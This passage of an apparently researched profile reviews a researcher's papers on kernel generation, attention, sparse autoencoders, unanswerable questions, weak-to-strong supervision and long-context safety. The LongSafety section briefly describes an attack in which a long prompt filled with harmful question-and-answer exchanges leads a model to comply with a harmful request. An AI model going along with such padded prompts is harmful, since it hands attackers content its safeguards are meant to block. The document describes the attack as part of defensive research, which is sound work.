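
| Model | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Speed-up, easy | Speed-up, medium | Speed-up, hard | Speed-up, average |
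|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Smith-235B-RL | 96.33% | 70% | 2.30 | 7.77 | 1.02 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.67% | 61% | 2.30 | 6.89 | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.33% | 77% | 2.14 | 5.83 | 2.02 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94.33% | 74% | 2.46 | 4.78 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.67% | 62% | 1.86 | 3.96 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.33% | 55% | 2.00 | 3.86 | 0.61 | 2.16 |
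| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.33% | 55% | 2.00 | 3.86 | 0.61 | 2.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.33% | 52% | 2.39 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 1.27 |

Kernel-Smith's model has the highest average speed-up, but only because of the medium tasks. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved about twice its speed-up, and Gemini and DeepSeek were ahead too. Claude also produced more correct kernels and beat PyTorch more often. The paper's rows for Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 are identical, so at least one is probably a copying error.

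The comparison dates from March 2026 and also leaves out other teams' specialised systems for the same job, such as CUDA Agent and Kevin. By August, the *Intern-S2-Preview* team was comparing its model with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, successors to the three strongest rivals in the table. Kernel-Smith's lead was narrow, so at least one of these newer models would probably beat it, though a direct test would have to run them in the same search.

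Software for running language models now includes kernels from the system. One sped up a routine in SGLang by a factor of 4.78, but the routine accounts for so little of the total delay that the total usually fell by less than 1%. Another sped up a routine in LMDeploy by a factor of 1.36 and raised the number of tokens per second by 1.85% to 3% when running a DeepSeek model. LMDeploy belongs to the InternLM project, so the SGLang result is better evidence that outside developers consider the kernels worth adopting. The largest speedup was 14.59 times, on a recently published DeepSeek module that nobody had yet tuned much.

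The team also adapted the system to convert code written for Nvidia chips into code for chips from MetaX, a Chinese company whose staff co-wrote the paper. A version with 30 billion parameters achieved a higher average speed-up on 45 common operations than much larger general models did.

### Training settings, data and research ideas

Several of Guo's other recent papers deal with pre-training. In January 2026 he was last of five authors on *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and sixth of seven on a companion paper about batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Both settings matter because a full training run is too expensive to repeat with many different values. dblp's *Xipeng Qiu* page spells his name "Qiping Guo" on the batch size paper.

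Guo has also worked on training data. He was last of eight authors on *FastMCTS* (2025), which generates worked solutions to maths problems for models to learn from. The usual method generates each solution independently and keeps the correct ones, which yields many examples for easy problems but few for hard ones. FastMCTS instead explores a tree of partial solutions. It produced over 30% more correct solutions for the same number of generated tokens, and models trained on them scored 3.9% higher. Guo was also third of eleven authors on *CritiQ* (2025), which derives written criteria for good training data from about 30 pairs of texts that people have compared, then trains a model to apply those criteria on a large scale.

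His interest in attention has continued as well. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, with Guo as fifth of nine authors, changed how models keep track of word order. Most current models rotate queries and keys in the way that Llama does. Comparing the two gives a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and standard attention uses only the real part. For a pair of numbers in the query that points in the same direction as the matching pair in the key, the two parts are proportional to

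real: cos(θΔ)  imaginary, with its sign reversed: sin(θΔ)

where Δ is the distance between the tokens and θ is the speed of rotation. The cosine is largest when the distance is zero. The sine is zero there and grows at first, so the imaginary part gives more weight to distant text.

The method, RoPE++, adds attention heads that use the imaginary part. These heads can share the existing keys and values, so a model can have twice as many heads without a larger cache, or the same number with half the cache. In tests on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, the version with twice as many heads beat the standard method, and the version with half the cache roughly matched it. Liu and colleagues trained only small models, with 376 million and 776 million parameters, so it is unclear whether large models would benefit as much.

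Other 2026 publications address similar questions in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Guo was fifth of seven authors on *LongLLaDA*, about long texts, and sixth of eight on *Sparse-dLLM*, about reducing what such models store. He was also sixth of seven on *Explicit Multi-head Attention*, about how attention heads interact, and 16th of 18 on *TL-GRPO*. *TL-GRPO* uses reinforcement learning on individual turns of a repeated improvement process, an approach close to Kernel-Smith's.

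*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) is about choosing research topics. Tong, Li and colleagues, with Guo as 13th of 23 authors, trained a model to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. They drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching each pair by field and date. The model reads the titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks a paper, and it gets a reward if it is right.

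The best version, with 30 billion parameters, chose correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. The difference, about 11 pairs in a test of 1,000, is too small to show which model is better. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, which suggests that it had learned more than how particular papers fared.

Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Given a paper, the second model generates several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The trained model's ideas beat the original model's in such comparisons. But citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame, and a model that learns from them may favour crowded topics. A stronger test would be to carry out the proposed projects and see which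 produce useful results.

*Beyond Real* lists Guo under both Shanghai Innovation Institute and Shanghai AI Lab. The paper on scientific taste lists him only under the institute, and Kernel-Smith, which came out the same month, lists him only under the lab, so he seems to have been connected with both at once.

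## What part have interpretability and safety played in his work?

Interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and safety (making models behave as people intend) are a small part of Guo's work. Of his 67 preprints listed on dblp in May 2025, two are about finding meaningful parts inside language models and two are directly about alignment or safety. He was a corresponding author on two of these four, one about attention heads and one about learning from a weaker supervisor. Several other preprints cover related problems, such as false answers.

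### Attention heads that link related words

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. One proposed explanation is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If a text contains "a nice" and later another "a", the head raises the score of "nice". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying.

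In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues asked whether some attention heads also use relations between words, for example by raising the score of "writing" when they attend to "pen". Guo was second of seven authors and the corresponding author. Jie Ren, the first author, did the work as an intern at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Guo may have supervised it. The paper lists a pjlab.org.cn address for Guo, which means he had joined the laboratory by 2024.

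The team tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 attention heads, on 1,000 passages with labelled relations. For each pair of related words, they measured a head's behaviour in three steps:

1. They found the positions from which the head attended mainly to the first word, giving it over 2.2 times as much attention as any other.
2. They calculated how far the head's output raised the probability of each word already in the text, compared with the average for those words. They counted anything below average as zero.
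3. They divided the increase for the related word by the total increase for all the words:

   relation index = q(related word) / Σ q(each earlier word)

An index of 1 would mean that the head promoted only the related word. The highest scores for links between verbs and their subjects or objects were close to 0.3, while scores for an arbitrary word stayed below 0.1. The team also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each. In this test, they replaced the names of things with single letters and removed common function words. The model had to rely on the passage to find the relations, but the text was no longer natural English.

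To study in-context learning, the team trained another model of about a billion parameters from scratch, saving a copy every 200 steps, and found that it learned to use context in stages. From the start of training, its predictions improved with more context. After about 400 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, it began to answer in the format of the examples. It began to answer simple classification tasks correctly at around 1,400 steps, and harder tasks about word relations at around 2,000. Some heads' relation indexes started rising between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, at about the same time as the model began to answer correctly.

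Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. Their evidence is only correlational, since many other things in a model change during the same steps, and some of the heads had started developing much earlier. A stronger test would be to switch the heads off and see whether the ability disappears. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off ordinary induction heads and found that models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. They also identified "concept" heads, which copy whole words and matter for tasks such as translation. This supports the idea that some heads work with meaning, but the concept heads differ from those Ren studied and don't confirm the 2024 result.

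### Llama Scope

Attention heads are parts of a model's design, but a concept may not correspond to any single part. A model's internal vectors usually mix many concepts, and each number in a vector contributes to several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of a long list, then rebuilds the original vector from those features:

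f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector, f holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms. TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, so the autoencoder has to find features that describe the vector well with only a few active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

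In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta. At each of four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, they trained one autoencoder with 32,768 features and another with 131,072, which makes about 21 million features in total. The number of distinct concepts must be much lower, because neighbouring layers carry similar information and the larger autoencoders find many of the same features as the smaller ones.

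The team measured how many features were active at once, how much of the variation in the original vectors the reconstruction captured, and how much worse the model predicted text when it used the reconstruction. The last measure is important because a vector can look well reconstructed while its remaining errors still affect the model's behaviour, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes.

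The larger autoencoders gave better reconstructions, split some broad features into narrower ones, and found new features. The autoencoders also worked reasonably well on longer texts and on the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, so other researchers can study these cases without training a new set.

Guo is eighth of the twelve authors. The paper does not list individual contributions and gives contact addresses only for Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu, so there is no basis for crediting Guo with a particular part.

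Llama Scope was still in public use in 2026, when Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, hosted it and *MoRFI*, a paper about identifying features, cited it. OpenMOSS has also made a successor, *Llama Scope R1*. Its autoencoders, available on Neuronpedia, are for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. The company Goodfire published rival autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire used the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model but covered only layer 19, so Llama Scope is better suited to following a computation from layer to layer.

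More recent papers criticize sparse autoencoders in general. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that they learn incorrect features if the number of features allowed to be active at once is wrong, and Llama Scope's designers had to choose that number. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can perform well even if its features are not reproducible. In one of its tests, five times as much data raised a standard performance score only from 0.945 to 0.961. If another training run would produce different features, researchers should be cautious about treating any one set as the concepts the model uses.

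### Recognising unanswerable questions

Guo's work on reliability began before either interpretability paper. He was third of six authors, all but one of them at Fudan, on *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It tested 20 models on questions without a definite answer, such as "Are we alone in the universe?" The dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 such questions and 2,337 answerable ones. A program counted a response as uncertain if it was similar enough to any of a list of sentences expressing uncertainty.

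Larger models did better, as did models trained to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had the highest F1 score of the models, 75.47, compared with 84.93 for people. GPT-4 answered only 100 questions, and the human score is the average of two volunteers who also judged 100.

The test is narrower than the title suggests. Nobody can answer the questions that models are meant to decline, so a model can do well by recognising that type of question without knowing where its own knowledge ends. The scoring also ignores whether answers to the other questions are correct, so a confident wrong answer counts as a success and "I don't know" counts as a mistake. This matters because GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses the dataset, but only to measure how often models decline the unanswerable questions.

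### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If AI systems become better than people at some tasks, people may no longer be able to check the systems' work reliably. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed studying this problem by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisor. They hoped the strong model would outperform the weak one, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. The risk is that the strong model learns the weak model's mistakes instead.

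The usual measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 40, the student scores 55 and the ceiling is 60, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 75%.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to keep the student from copying mistakes in maths. Guo was fifth of six authors and, with Qiu, one of two corresponding authors. An obvious solution is to remove answers that the teacher seems unsure of, but these tend to be answers to hard questions. As the team made the filter stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Their method therefore has two stages:

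1. The weak model answers each question ten times. If its most common answer appears often enough, the question and answer go into the training set. The strong model then trains on that set.
2. The newly trained strong model answers the discarded questions several times. The team again keeps only the consistent answers, adds them to the first set, and trains the original strong model on everything.

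The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The weak and ceiling scores follow from the accuracies and PGR values in the paper.

| Models and test | Weak teacher | Ordinary method | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Ceiling | Final PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 120.50% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 121.28% |
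| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 90.04% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 126.83% |

The paper gives the ordinary method's accuracy for Llama 3 on MATH as 18.2, but the PGR it reports, 36.17%, implies 27.2.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. The second added 0.8 and 0.6 points on MATH, or four and three questions in a test of 500. PGR exaggerates some differences. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the teacher and the ceiling are only about 5.6 points apart, so each point of accuracy adds 18 points of PGR.

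Three of the four students beat the supposed ceiling, which means the teacher's filtered answers were better training material than the datasets' correct solutions. This is possibly because the teachers were finished chat models, which had already learned to write out their reasoning clearly, so they may be a poor stand-in for a human supervisor who doesn't understand the task.

The filter also removes only mistakes that the teacher makes inconsistently, so a wrong answer passes if the teacher repeats it ten times. The best cut-off varied between tasks, and choosing it by test score requires correct answers, which people wouldn't have for tasks beyond their ability. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only maths and that choosing the cut-off automatically is still an open problem.

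Theoretical work supports their concern about overfitting. In experiments with small networks, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) found that a student trained on 75 examples fitted them perfectly but did little better than its teacher on new ones. With 2,000 examples, the student outperformed the teacher. With 20,000, it improved at first but got worse when trained too long.

### Safety in long texts

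Guo's work on long texts also led to a safety paper. A model that refuses a harmful request in a short prompt may comply when the same request comes with a very long text. For example, an attacker can fill the prompt with conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented a training set to address this and appeared at a workshop in 2025. Guo was fifth of fourteen authors, and seventh of fifteen on an earlier version, *LongSafetyBench*.

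The set has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe response. In some examples, only the question is harmful. In others, part or all of the text is harmful. The team trained six models on the set and tested them with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, in which one option was usually a safe and relevant response. All six chose safe responses more often, with gains ranging from 3.4 points for LLaMA3.2-3B to 15.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 51.44% to 66.52%. Average scores on general abilities also rose slightly. However, LLaMA3.2-3B fell from 52.47% to 43.47% on partly harmful texts, contrary to the paper's claim that every model improved on every type.

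The team also tested whether the long texts themselves were necessary. They trained two models on several kinds of safety data, mixing each kind with the same amount of ordinary long-text data.

| Safety data | LLaMA3.1-8B, safe responses | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 43.19% | 51.44% |
| HH-RLHF, a standard short set | 44.70% | 52.26% |
| BeaverTails, a standard short set | 46.40% | 50.80% |
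| LongSafety without the long texts | 50.40% | 59.06% |
| Full LongSafety | 54.50% | 63.68% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety examples plus general long-text training are not enough. The results support this, but about three-fifths of the gain remained without the long texts, so the choice of questions and responses mattered more than length.

Choosing a safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer. A separate project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, tested 16 models on open-ended tasks, and most gave safe answers less than 55% of the time. Models that were safe with short prompts weren't necessarily safe with long ones.

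### His own views

Guo does not appear to have spoken for himself about interpretability, alignment or AI risk in any public talk, interview, post or essay, in English or Chinese. In papers he co-wrote, Shi and colleagues call aligning AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate "the central problem of superalignment", and Ren and colleagues write that the lack of transparency in language models raises concerns about trust. These statements come from introductions by six and seven authors, so they don't show how important Guo himself considers either problem.
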